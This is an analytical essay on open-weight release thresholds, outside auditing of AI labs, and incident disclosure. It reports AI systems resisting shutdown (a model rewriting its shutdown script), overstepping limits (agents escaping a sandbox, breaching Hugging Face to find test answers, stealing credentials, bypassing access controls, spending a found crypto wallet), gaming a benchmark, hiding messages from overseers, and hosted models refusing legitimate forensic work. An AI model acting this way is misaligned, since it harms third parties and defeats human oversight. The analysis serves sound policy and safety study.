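TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) stresses that DeepSeek doesn't use an overall benchmark ranking to set the level. This is sensible because a model can trail the leaders on average and still be the best available at one dangerous task.

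Testing without the provider's filters is sensible too, since they don't come with the downloaded weights. About a week before the policy appeared, Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, reported that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script at a rate of 40% without the filters and 12% with them, according to ChinaTechNews.

DeepSeek also distinguishes between what a model can do and what it tends to do. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026) gives the example that a model able to deceive people isn't necessarily inclined to. The distinction is useful for a hosted model, whose developer can watch for changes in behaviour. It is less reassuring for published weights, where ability should count for more, because a hostile user can train a new inclination into a model that already has the ability.

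DeepSeek's ethics committee has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs. They come from the management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*. DeepSeek may invite outside experts "when necessary". It also promises to keep the people who test models organisationally independent of those who manage releases, which matters because several committee members will presumably have a stake in shipping the product. 刘 doubts that companies will keep self-imposed safety promises once these conflict with commercial interests.

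If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek can pause the release, switch to another version of the model or remove the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策 明确高风险模型开源红线* (2026). Alibaba and Tencent had already released advanced models with reduced offensive hacking abilities before DeepSeek published its policy, according to the Bulgarian article *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*. It is unclear how well such reductions survive fine-tuning, because hacking and ordinary programming have much in common.

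DeepSeek has not yet visibly given anything up under the policy. Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) notes that the company named no model it would hold back. DeepSeek also plans to review the policy at least once a year, according to Bnews' *DeepSeek công bố chính sách quản lý rủi ro AI*, so it could tighten or loosen the rules before they apply to any L3 model.

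### What an outsider can check

The safety margin at L3 is the most important condition in the policy and the hardest to verify. DeepSeek documents it internally and, as ChinaTechNews points out, has not committed to publishing the full analysis. The company also sets no fixed numerical limits, and says its red lines rest mainly on expert judgement and an emerging international discussion. If DeepSeek publishes an L3 model, outsiders will know that it believes a margin exists, but not how wide the margin is, which tests DeepSeek used or whether anyone on the committee disagreed.

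Outsiders can check some of the rest, but only after the release, when a mistaken classification can no longer be reversed. They can see whether the model card contains the promised statement. Once they have the weights, they can also compare the model with its rivals to estimate which level it should have received, and repeat the tests without filters, since a downloaded copy has none.

A decision to withhold weights is even harder to check, because outsiders can test only the hosted service. DeepSeek could keep a model closed to sell access but say it did so for safety. Meta's critics can raise the same suspicion about Muse Spark, and neither company can dispel it with an internal document.

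DeepSeek could publish more without helping attackers. It could name the tests, give the scores with filters off, and state which scores would have stopped the release, while keeping the dangerous prompts and answers private. Some closed labs' frameworks have similar gaps, but a closed lab that sets its threshold too high can add filters after release, so a threshold that outsiders can't verify is a more serious weakness when the weights are published.

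### Stricter thresholds for weights

DeepSeek drew on earlier Chinese work in its policy, which refers to the red-line categories in a general framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. In November 2026 Concordia AI and Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.3, published a companion to that framework, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. In it, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) argue that a developer should treat an open-weight model as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a hosted one.

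They first consider who might use the model, since a release reaches everyone from amateurs to groups with resources like the developer's own. An amateur may know only how to copy a jailbreak from the internet, but a professional team can strip the safeguards from a large model and post the altered version, which the amateur can then download.

Tse and colleagues want developers to judge a model by what a well-resourced attacker could get out of it through fine-tuning. They call such worst-case tests a necessary step before releasing weights. Switching off server filters, as DeepSeek does, isn't enough, because the model's trained refusals stay in place. Tse and colleagues also report that the gap in dangerous abilities between a model with and without safeguards grows with the model's size, so a test on a small version could badly understate the danger of a large one.

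The developer then weighs the world's exposure to harm against society's ability to absorb it. Exposure depends on where people will run the model, who might misuse it and what it can do. Better network security and compulsory checks on DNA orders increase society's ability to absorb harm. The same model could therefore be too dangerous to publish this year and acceptable next year, after hospitals have updated their systems. This is a better criterion than distance from the frontier. However, Tse and colleagues recommend an overall judgement rather than a formula, so two honest developers could easily reach opposite conclusions.

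They sort models into three zones:

- In the green zone, the risk is broadly acceptable even if someone removes the safeguards, and the developer publishes the weights.
- In the yellow zone, the developer restricts or stages the release. It might admit vetted researchers first, or host the model while it evaluates whether to publish.
- In the red zone, the developer suspends the release.

Developers should review whether the trend across releases justifies a different threshold. They should repeat the relevant tests whenever they change the model's training data, its tools or how they release it.

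If a published model is later found to belong in the red zone, Tse and colleagues suggest measures that others can take. Hosting sites can check users' identities and monitor use. Researchers can use watermarks or fingerprints to trace altered copies to the original, though a determined person can remove these. Such measures might slow the spread of a dangerous model, but they don't get the weights back.

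The framework cites GLM-5.3 as an example of staged release. Z.ai first let vetted security partners evaluate the model in controlled settings, then widened access and offered an API, and finally published the full weights. Z.ai helped write the framework, so this is partly a company's description of its own conduct. The staging gave defenders some time, but it couldn't make up for weak safeguards. By the framework's reasoning, the remaining risk depends largely on whether a model's safety training survives further training after release, and GLM-5.3's safeguards failed even without fine-tuning.

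The two Chinese documents differ on loss of control. DeepSeek includes it among its four areas, but Tse and colleagues leave it out of their list of risks that open weights make worse because they see no substantial evidence that open weights increase it. Concordia AI's own test of the DeepSeek model gives some reason to doubt their view. If filters reduce attempts to avoid shutdown from 40% to 12%, people who run downloaded copies without filters lose a useful safeguard. One experiment on one model is weak evidence, but DeepSeek's broader list looks like the safer choice.

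*Beyond the Binary* puts a heavier burden on the publisher, proposing that developers open a model only when there is credible evidence that they can effectively mitigate the risks. AI safety institutes and other outside experts would assess systems and define thresholds, and governments would turn those standards into policy. At DeepSeek, by contrast, the company's own committee decides about its models. Using outside judges would address much of the complaint about internal margins.

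The difficulty is deciding what counts as credible evidence. David Krueger's warning that tests can show danger but not safety applies fully here. For biology, a developer might point to filtered training data. For hacking, nobody has comparable evidence on a frontier model, so under a strict reading of the proposal, the most capable coding models would stay closed for now. The proposal's supporters should probably say so openly, since "selective openness" suggests a milder policy.

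### Choosing people instead of models

A developer can also give the weights only to applicants it approves, which spares it from judging whether a model is safe for everyone. Giving vetted researchers the weights satisfies most of the scientific case for openness, because they can fine-tune the model and study its internal activity. But the restriction works only if the weights don't spread beyond the approved recipients. Meta tried this approach with the first Llama in February 2023, and the weights leaked within days.

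A leak becomes more likely as more people receive the weights, so this rule suits a few well-secured laboratories better than thousands of academics. The leak of Llama in 2023 did little damage because the model was weak by today's standards. A similar leak of a model like Mythos would be a full public release without any of the preparation.

Anthropic keeps the weights and lets chosen partners use the model, as it did when it offered Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. If it had misjudged a partner, it could have ended that partner's access the same day.

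The rule's mistakes are harder to see when Anthropic excludes someone it should have admitted. A small hospital has no security team to apply, and a volunteer who maintains an important piece of software may never hear of the programme. When a commercial model's guardrails blocked Hugging Face's responders in July, they turned to an open-weight model, which they could use without anyone's approval. Partner-only release also lets one company decide who counts as a defender, and Anthropic may more readily trust large firms that are already its customers.

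Z.ai and Anthropic both began by giving access to selected security partners, but Z.ai then published the weights. The first stage is useful in either case. A closed lab can still use what it learns there to change who gets access later, whereas a developer that has already promised to publish by a certain date, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3, will find it awkward to change its plans if it discovers problems.

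### One model under three rules

Suppose a developer has a new model that is strong at hacking and weak in biology. The scores below are invented, and a higher score means a more dangerous ability.

| Area | New model | Best open model | Best closed model with an API | DeepSeek's level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 70 | 60 | 80 | L2 |
| Chemical and biological risks | 40 | 64 | 84 | L1 |
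| Harmful manipulation | 50 | 60 | 76 | L1 |
| Loss of control | 52 | 60 | 76 | L1 |
| Average | 53 | 61 | 79 | Not used |

Under DeepSeek's policy, the hacking score puts the model at L2, and the weak biology score doesn't lower that level. DeepSeek could host the model after a red-line analysis, with filters and monitoring in place. To publish the weights, it would also have to test the model without filters, consider a staged release and get the ethics committee's approval. The committee might well agree, perhaps after giving security teams a head start.

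The same model's level depends heavily on what other companies do. If a rival publishes an open model that scores 72 at hacking, the new model drops to L1 and no longer needs a red-line analysis or the committee's approval, so a careless release by another company would relax DeepSeek's rule. If the leading closed lab instead restricts its best model to partners, and the best model still available through an API scores 68, the new model rises to L3 and its weights stay private unless DeepSeek can document a margin.

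**Staying behind the frontier.** The new model's average score is 53, below the best open model and well below the best closed one. A developer that looked only at the average would publish at once, even though the model would be the most capable hacking tool anyone could download. Under a more careful version of the rule, the developer would check when a closed model first scored 70 at hacking. If that was two months ago and the required lag is six months, the developer waits four more months and then publishes, regardless of how defences have changed in the meantime.

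Under the Concordia AI and Z.ai framework, the developer has to test how dangerous an attacker could make the model. Suppose that hostile fine-tuning raises the hacking score from 70 to 81 and the biology score from 40 to 45. Biology remains a minor concern, particularly if the developer filtered the training data rather than only teaching the model to refuse. But the altered model beats the best closed model at hacking. Tse and colleagues want open releases that exceed the closed frontier to receive the most intensive evaluation and a third-party audit. The developer would first give access to vetted security partners and withhold the weights until it could show that the altered model stayed short of the red line.

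Suppose the developer has underestimated the model, and fine-tuning can raise its hacking score to 90. If only partners have access, the developer can decide against a wider release and lose some sales. If the weights are already public, it can warn defenders and ask hosting sites to delete their copies, but anyone who has downloaded the model can keep using it.

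## Giving outside auditors access

DeepSeek's safety margin may be sound, but it is documented in the company's files, and publishing a model's weights wouldn't reveal it. Auditors need the developer's permission to check a margin like this. What they can find out depends on whether they have access to the model's answers, its weights, or the company's records and staff.

### Answers, weights and records

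In early 2024, outside auditors of the leading closed models mostly worked by sending requests and reading the replies. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argued that this was not enough and classified the alternatives by what an auditor can see.

With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs and read outputs. Intermediate "grey-box" forms give the auditor some further information, such as the probability the model gives each possible next word. White-box access lets the auditor examine the weights and internal activity, and fine-tune the model. Casper and colleagues also describe "outside-the-box" access to training data, code, documentation and the developer's own test results. Later proposals add interviews with staff.

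Black-box access requires few resources, and it tests the system that customers actually use. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats it as the minimum for an informative audit, partly because the same tests work on models of any design. Google went further while lobbying the European Union in 2021. It claimed there would always be better ways to verify an AI system than direct access to its source code. Casper and colleagues call that claim unsubstantiated.

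The trouble is that nobody can try more than a tiny share of the possible inputs. Suppose an auditor sends n requests that resemble ordinary use and sees no harmful answer. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean result is

(1 − p)^n.

If a model fails on a fraction p of requests, the chance of seeing no failures in n random tests falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. So 10,000 clean answers are still compatible with a failure rate of 0.03%, and a service that handles a billion requests a day could fail 300,000 times daily. Attackers are a bigger problem, because they don't choose their requests at random. If a backdoor responds only to one sequence of three words from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are 125 trillion possible sequences. Trying them all at a thousand requests a second would take about 4,000 years.

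An auditor with the weights can search much more efficiently for inputs that produce harmful answers. They can calculate how small changes to the input would raise or lower the chance of a harmful answer, make the changes that raise it, and repeat. This is harder with text than with images because words, unlike pixel values, can't be changed by tiny amounts, so attacks on language models rely on approximations. These attacks often produce strings of apparent gibberish that no human tester would think of. The auditor can also fine-tune the model to see whether this restores abilities that its safety training suppressed.

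White-box access can also provide some evidence that a problem is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who suspects that a chatbot adjusts its answers to users' politics. With black-box access, the auditor can compare the answers given to self-described conservatives and liberals, but finding no difference is informative only about the questions asked. With white-box access, the auditor can train a simple program to predict a user's politics from the model's internal activity. If the program fails, the model probably doesn't represent users' politics, though the program might have been too simple to find the signal.

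Company records can show who made which decision and why, which even complete knowledge of the weights wouldn't reveal. They also show which tests the developer ran, so the auditor can spend time on the ones it skipped, and what managers did about bad results. Training data are just as useful. Researchers who searched widely used datasets found hateful and child-abuse material that others had overlooked. Records are limited, however, because the company writes them and usually chooses which ones to hand over.

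### Six questions for an audit

| Question | Black-box access | White-box access | Documents, data and staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the model have a hidden behaviour? | Only if a tester hits on the trigger | Better odds, but no guarantee | May show how it got there, if someone kept a record |
| Did biased or illegal material enter the training data? | Hints in the answers | Biased associations, but not where they came from | Yes, because the auditor can search the data |
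| What could a hostile user bring out by fine-tuning? | Very little | A good deal, because the auditor can try it | The developer's code and settings make the attempt cheaper |
| Were the developer's safety tests adequate? | The auditor can look for failures they missed | The auditor can run harder tests | Shows what the company tested, skipped or left out of its report |
| Are people misusing the model? | No | No | Yes for a hosted model, if the auditor sees the usage logs |
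| Does the company have a stronger model in internal use? | No | No | Yes, from internal scores and interviews |

A developer that publishes weights gives everyone the access described in the first two columns, and no closed lab offers anything comparable. AISI, CAISI, Irregular and Anthropic's researchers could all test Z.ai's models because the weights were public, and Z.ai couldn't edit what they wrote. Several teams could also test the same weights and correct one another.

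Open models have helped auditors of closed ones too. According to Casper and colleagues, researchers found some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by developing them on an open model and then trying them on the closed ones. Criminals can do the same. Zingg and colleagues point out that knowledge of the weights helps people attack a model as well as defend it, and that repairs that take few resources don't hold up well. They conclude that openness can currently favour the attacker.

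Open weights help least with the last two rows. Someone who downloads Kimi K3 learns nothing about what other people do with their copies or about any stronger model Moonshot may be using internally. Moonshot could still invite auditors to read its records and interview its staff. OpenAI did something similar with gpt-oss when it had METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, review the methods of its worst-case experiments. METR later published its recommendations and OpenAI's response to them.

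A closed lab can show an auditor all three columns, but it chooses the auditor and sets the terms. Most labs have shown much less. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) found that, as of December 2025, most outside evaluators had the same access as ordinary customers. A few had seen internal documents or a model's unedited reasoning, but white-box access was rare. Evaluators worked under confidential contracts, and developers could influence the timing, scope and publication of their findings. Outsiders could therefore examine the inside of a good open model far more thoroughly than the inside of a leading closed one.

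Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, so that readers can tell a light review from a deep one. Level 1, the best of existing practice, relies heavily on information from the company. At level 2, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the leading companies, the auditor has more access, takes less on trust and assesses the company as a whole. At level 4, the auditor could rule out serious deception. Levels 3 and 4 aren't yet feasible, so every audit of a closed lab still depends partly on the lab's honesty.

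They also want audit findings to lapse when the facts behind them change, because a company may alter its model or filters within weeks of an audit.

### METR inside Anthropic

The best example of what records can reveal comes from Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), whose work with Anthropic deepened during 2026. In March, METR (2026) published a review of an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. In May, METR (2026) reviewed a report on the risks of automated AI research and did not think Anthropic had adequately supported the report's conclusion, which relied partly on a staff survey with too few respondents and overly coarse questions.

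In a much larger project, from mid-August to late October, METR studied how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes METR's list of what Anthropic shared, including test scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power, staff surveys and spending on AI agents. METR also interviewed about 15 key employees. The interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics, and in a few cases Anthropic withheld information altogether.

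METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate. It attributed most of the current speed-up to AI. An index of benchmark scores also grew faster, at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, describes the private version as less certain. There, Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but it considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated from the private data that one leading indicator implied a factor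 of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Anthropic's public sentence was consistent with its best estimate but left out how close that estimate was to the threshold. METR found the omission because it could read both versions. No test of Claude, black-box or white-box, could have exposed it.

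However, the public can't check most of METR's reasoning. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public. The published version, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The missing parts include the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow further progress. METR kept the right to say that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that material, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

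These redactions matter more than they would in a simple measurement. METR acknowledges that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain how to combine it. Another expert might interpret the evidence differently, but no one outside METR and Anthropic has been able to try. Readers can examine the benchmark trend for themselves, but they have to trust METR's judgement on the explanation for that trend and on the forecast.

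Such heavy redaction isn't inevitable. In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a METR pilot on the risks of AI agents that the companies use internally, and gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, except where noted, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. The later study dealt with how Anthropic builds its models so quickly, presumably the information a competitor would most like to have.

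### Trade secrets, theft and dangerous findings

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions on the day METR published. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish calls the evidence commercially sensitive and argues that publishing it would give others "a roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the risk METR was worried about. McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

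The roadmap argument is reasonable, but it is also convenient for a company with competitors, and outsiders can't tell how much of the hidden material it covers. It justifies keeping the evidence only from the public. A second auditor or a regulator could read the full version without publishing it. Brundage and colleagues recommend redacted reports for the public and complete ones for the company's board and, in some cases, government bodies. Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena the material.

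Theft of the weights is the usual objection to white-box access. Casper and colleagues reply that auditors don't need to take the file away. They describe three ways to let them work on it:

- The developer runs the auditor's programs on its own servers and returns the results, so the auditor can study the internal activity without copying the weights.
- The auditor writes and debugs tests on a mock version of the model, then submits them for the developer to run on the real one.
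- The auditor works on the developer's premises, under a confidentiality agreement, much as international inspectors visit nuclear plants.

Remote access is the hardest of these to secure. An auditor who can request enough internal measurements may be able to reconstruct parts of the model's weights, so someone has to decide which requests are safe. If the developer decides alone, it can refuse an unwelcome test on security grounds. Casper and colleagues suggest a process for settling such disputes.

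Attackers do target auditors. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In the first, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and in the second, they probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. The risk of such attacks is a good reason to make auditors use the developer's own equipment, but a weak reason to exclude them, because a lab already trusts many employees with the same secrets. Casper and colleagues think employees may be the greater risk, since rival companies regularly try to hire them.

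Some findings would be dangerous to publish, such as a working jailbreak for questions about biological weapons. The auditor can publicly report that the jailbreak exists and how serious it is, and give the details only to the developer. This works well for a hosted model, because the developer can fix the problem before the details are published. The developer of an open-weight model can't fix copies that people have already downloaded, so it may never be safe to publish the details.

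### Who chooses the auditor?

In October 2026 Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. Later that week Anthropic announced better terms for one reviewer, METR. *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a second Reuters article, carried by NDTV, reports that six METR employees now have Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto their findings. It can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly dispute without revealing what they cover.

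Anthropic compares this arrangement to regulators' practice of stationing inspectors permanently in large banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. The comparison overstates the auditor's independence, because a bank doesn't choose its inspectors and can't remove them. Customer data are also off limits, so even Anthropic's most trusted auditor can't independently establish how people misuse Claude.

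METR is the only evaluator in the highest of three tiers. Evaluators in the middle tier see less but, like METR, can publish without approval. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is in the lowest tier, although it is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report. Amodei regards biology as the area where openness is most dangerous, so it is awkward that Anthropic can block publication of an outside review of its own work in that area. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the review.

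Money is a less obvious problem in METR's case. Donations fund it, and it doesn't accept payment for its assessments, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In August METR reported raising commitments of around $71 million in six months. But METR acknowledges that AI companies give it access and free use of their models, which it relies on for research and engineering as well as evaluations. A lab that disliked its conclusions could withdraw both the access and the free use.

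So far METR hasn't behaved like a captive auditor. It called one Anthropic report inadequately supported and found that another understated the company's acceleration. It also spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents, and publicly disclosed that it had found several new vulnerabilities. None of these findings required Anthropic to cancel a product, though, and METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk was low. A finding that stopped a profitable launch would be a much harder test of the relationship.

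Brundage and colleagues cite the accounting frauds at Enron and Wirecard as examples of what can go wrong when financial auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. To avoid the same problem in AI auditing, they recommend disclosure of financial ties and a waiting period before people move between a lab and its auditor. Standard terms of engagement would make it harder for a company to shop for a lenient auditor. They also want a supervisory body that can revoke an auditor's accreditation.

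Many of the paper's authors work for organisations that test or audit AI, including METR, Apollo Research and SaferAI, and would benefit if companies bought more audits. Their proposals would nonetheless restrict auditors as well as labs. The most important omission for this dispute is that companies would still choose their own auditors. A regulator or an insurer could make that choice instead, or a supervisory body could assign auditors from an approved list.

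### Britain's testers and the White House

Government testers don't depend on a lab's money, but they can still lose access. Claude Mythos 5.1, released on 1 September 2026, was the first model Anthropic didn't let AISI test before release, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. Anthropic did give American bodies access. Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, told a parliamentary committee chair that Anthropic had said no organisation outside the United States had received the model.

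On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to hold new models back from British testers until American officials had reviewed them. A senior American official told Politico that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". The stated aim was to make sure that American systems were secure first, according to a Reuters report carried by CNA. The White House and the two companies didn't immediately respond to Reuters.

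That remark seems to conflict with AISI's recent work, since De Zoete's letter also mentioned that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release. American officials may have finished with that model earlier, or they may have applied the policy less strictly than the official suggested. AISI said only that it continued to work closely with the American government and the companies.

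If the request was only to wait, the damage depends on the launch schedule. Delaying a British test by a week does little harm when the launch is two months away, but it may make the test useless when the launch is in three days. METR published a summary of its own pre-release evaluation of Opus 5.5 on launch day, so at least one outside body had tested the model in time, though METR is American and Anthropic had chosen it.

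AISI had to wait for the public release of GLM-5.2 to test it, but no government could have blocked the testing after that. For a country without a frontier lab of its own, this independence is a strong practical argument for open models. A closed lab can give testers access before a launch, but in September 2026 British testers learned that this access could depend on the US government.

### Researchers nobody invited

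Most people who find flaws in AI models have no agreement with the developer. They buy an ordinary account and try to make the model misbehave, just as a criminal would. In March 2024 more than 100 researchers signed an open letter asking AI companies to protect this work, according to Mezha's *Провідні дослідники штучного інтелекту вважають, що OpenAI, Meta та інші великі компанії*. They feared that companies would ban their accounts or sue them.

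Their fears came from the companies' terms of service. 01net's *Lettera aperta per la ricerca e valutazione indipendente dell’AI*, an account of the letter, explains that the terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and others often prohibited research into a model's vulnerabilities at the time. Companies enforced these rules unevenly and didn't always explain suspensions, and researchers had no formal way to justify their work. Even without a lawsuit, a ban could be serious because many researchers needed the same account for other research.

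The signatories asked for a legal "safe harbour", which is a promise not to sue people who test a model in good faith, and a technical one, which would protect those people's accounts from suspension. Software companies have long made similar promises to people who report security flaws.

Shayne Longpre and colleagues developed the idea in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025). They proposed a standard form for reporting flaws and rules of conduct for the researchers who look for them. Developers would run disclosure programmes that cover a broad range of flaws and come with legal protection. Longpre and colleagues also wanted a way to pass reports on to everyone affected, because a jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on others.

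Criminals could abuse a safe harbour by claiming to be researchers. If it protected everyone who made that claim, monitoring would be useless, because a company couldn't close an account until it had disproved the claim. Brundage and colleagues therefore want the protection to depend on following established good practice, and they want victims of real harm to still have a remedy. A developer might ask researchers to register an account in advance, report their findings promptly and keep dangerous outputs private. These conditions would still deter some people, particularly those who don't want to tell a company that they are investigating it.

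An appeal after a ban is a poor substitute for access granted in advance. Few appeals against Anthropic's bans succeed, and nobody outside the company knows how many of the appeals came from researchers, or how many researchers avoided tests that might have got them banned.

People who test an open-weight model on their own computers don't risk losing an account. If they find a flaw, however, the developer can correct it in the next version but has no list of the people who downloaded the last one, so a warning may never reach a hospital or start-up that is still running it.

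## Reporting failures and deciding who answers for them

After an AI model causes harm, someone has to notice, tell the people affected, fix the cause and answer for the damage. The steps that tend to fail are different for closed and open-weight models.

| Stage | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | The lab has records of what the model did but may read them too late | Anyone can find a fault in the weights, but nobody can watch private copies |
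| Disclosure | The lab decides what to tell, and when, unless an outsider finds out first | Whoever finds a fault can publish it but can't reach everyone who runs the model |
| Repair | The lab can correct or withdraw the model for everyone | The developer can publish a new version, which each user may ignore |
| Responsibility | One company trained, tested and ran the model | The developer, modifier, hosting platform and deployer may be four strangers |

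### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could find and exploit flaws in software. It tested GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger research model that it never meant to release, both without the filters that protect its public products. The models worked as agents, carrying out long tasks without supervision, in an environment that was supposed to keep them off the internet.

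According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, agents reached the internet on 8 July. They inferred that Hugging Face might store the answers to the test and went looking for them. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems, ran code on 41 dataset servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion, when its monitoring system flagged it. Its staff closed the hole, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) made the attack public on 16 July, and the company also reported it to law enforcement. The company could tell that an autonomous agent was responsible, but not which model powered it or whether that model was hosted or open-weight.

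To reconstruct the attack, Hugging Face had to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. It first tried leading models through commercial APIs, which meant submitting large amounts of real attack code. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, Z.ai's open-weight model, on its own machines. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and Hugging Face didn't have to send the attack data or stolen credentials outside the company.

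OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about the safety of its own data. Two days later, an alert about other activity in its research systems led OpenAI to investigate. On 20 July its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials. OpenAI (2026) disclosed the incident publicly the next day.

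OpenAI had missed earlier warnings. In late May an internal team saw an agent leaving messages for other agents and noticed some unauthorised internet access. On 27 June responders traced another alert to ExploitGym, and the on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 5 July OpenAI discovered that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal service. It shut the service down and made repairs, then resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, one day before agents reached the internet again. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some of these signals could have prompted an earlier response.

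OpenAI therefore had the records a closed lab is supposed to have but didn't understand them in time. Once it did, it could take steps that aren't possible after a public release. By 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the research model, and it moved the weights into restricted storage. Even inside one company this took some searching, since OpenAI found and shut down another version from the same family on 29 July.

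### What each side made of it

Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, took the breach as proof that AI safety "won't be solved by any single company working in secret" and called for every defender to have broad access to AI. Nvidia and its allies used the blocked forensic work to argue for open models. Shivam points out that a closed model crossed the boundary, yet the breach became part of a debate in Washington about restricting open models.

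OpenAI's main lesson was that security has to keep pace with what models can do. It also argued that security teams need models with strong hacking skills. It admitted Hugging Face to its trusted access programme, which gives approved defenders access to these models. ElcomSoft's *An AI agent broke into Hugging Face* noted that OpenAI's announcement mentioned Hugging Face's use of open models but left out that hosted models had refused the work.

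Hugging Face was more cautious in its disclosure than either camp was in citing it. The company advised defenders to have a capable model vetted and ready on their own machines before an incident, but added that this was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

The breach shows that a closed model can do serious harm before anyone outside the lab has used it, and that an open-weight model can be valuable when hosted services refuse legitimate work. It doesn't show that defenders need public weights, because a closed model might have done the analysis if Hugging Face had already belonged to a trusted access programme, though that would have meant sending the stolen credentials to another company. Running GLM-5.2 also takes hardware and skills that Hugging Face has but a small hospital probably doesn't.

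The breach is also weak evidence on whether to publish weights, because it happened during an internal test. Moonshot or Z.ai could have the same accident the week before a release, and nobody could tell from the published weights. The breach is weak evidence about OpenAI's products too. In a test OpenAI designed afterwards, adding the instructions and software that surround the models in ChatGPT could reduce their tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. OpenAI measured this itself, but it is plausible that a model behaves differently with its usual controls in place.

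A single incident can't show whether open or closed models cause more harm. A count of known incidents can't either, because it would miss most misuse of downloaded models.

### How much closed labs have disclosed

OpenAI's list of incidents grew quickly after the breach, partly because outsiders kept finding more. On 4 September researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported about 17,000 posts by OpenAI agents on a German wiki for software developers. The wiki had received roughly 20 edits in the previous decade. The next day OpenAI acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The company also promised a framework for reporting such behaviour.

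A few days later, Fortune (2026) reported evidence that the agents had reached a dozen more websites. They had requested one Vanderbilt University news page tens of thousands of times, which wrote their queries about FBI crime data and one user's access key into a log that anyone could read.

OpenAI published its first six reports under the new framework on 16 September (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). By mid-October its disclosure page listed 19 incidents. Forlini (2026) found in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that most dated from May or June and that OpenAI had discovered or disclosed them months later. The four newest all dated from June, and OpenAI did not learn of three of them until August or September.

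In one of these, which OpenAI rated critical, a model bypassed the access controls of a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. Its written reasoning included repeated questions about whether this was ethical. Another AI model that graded its work didn't consistently flag the behaviour. In another, on 26 June, a model made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that it had found online and that the testers hadn't given it. OpenAI discovered this in September.

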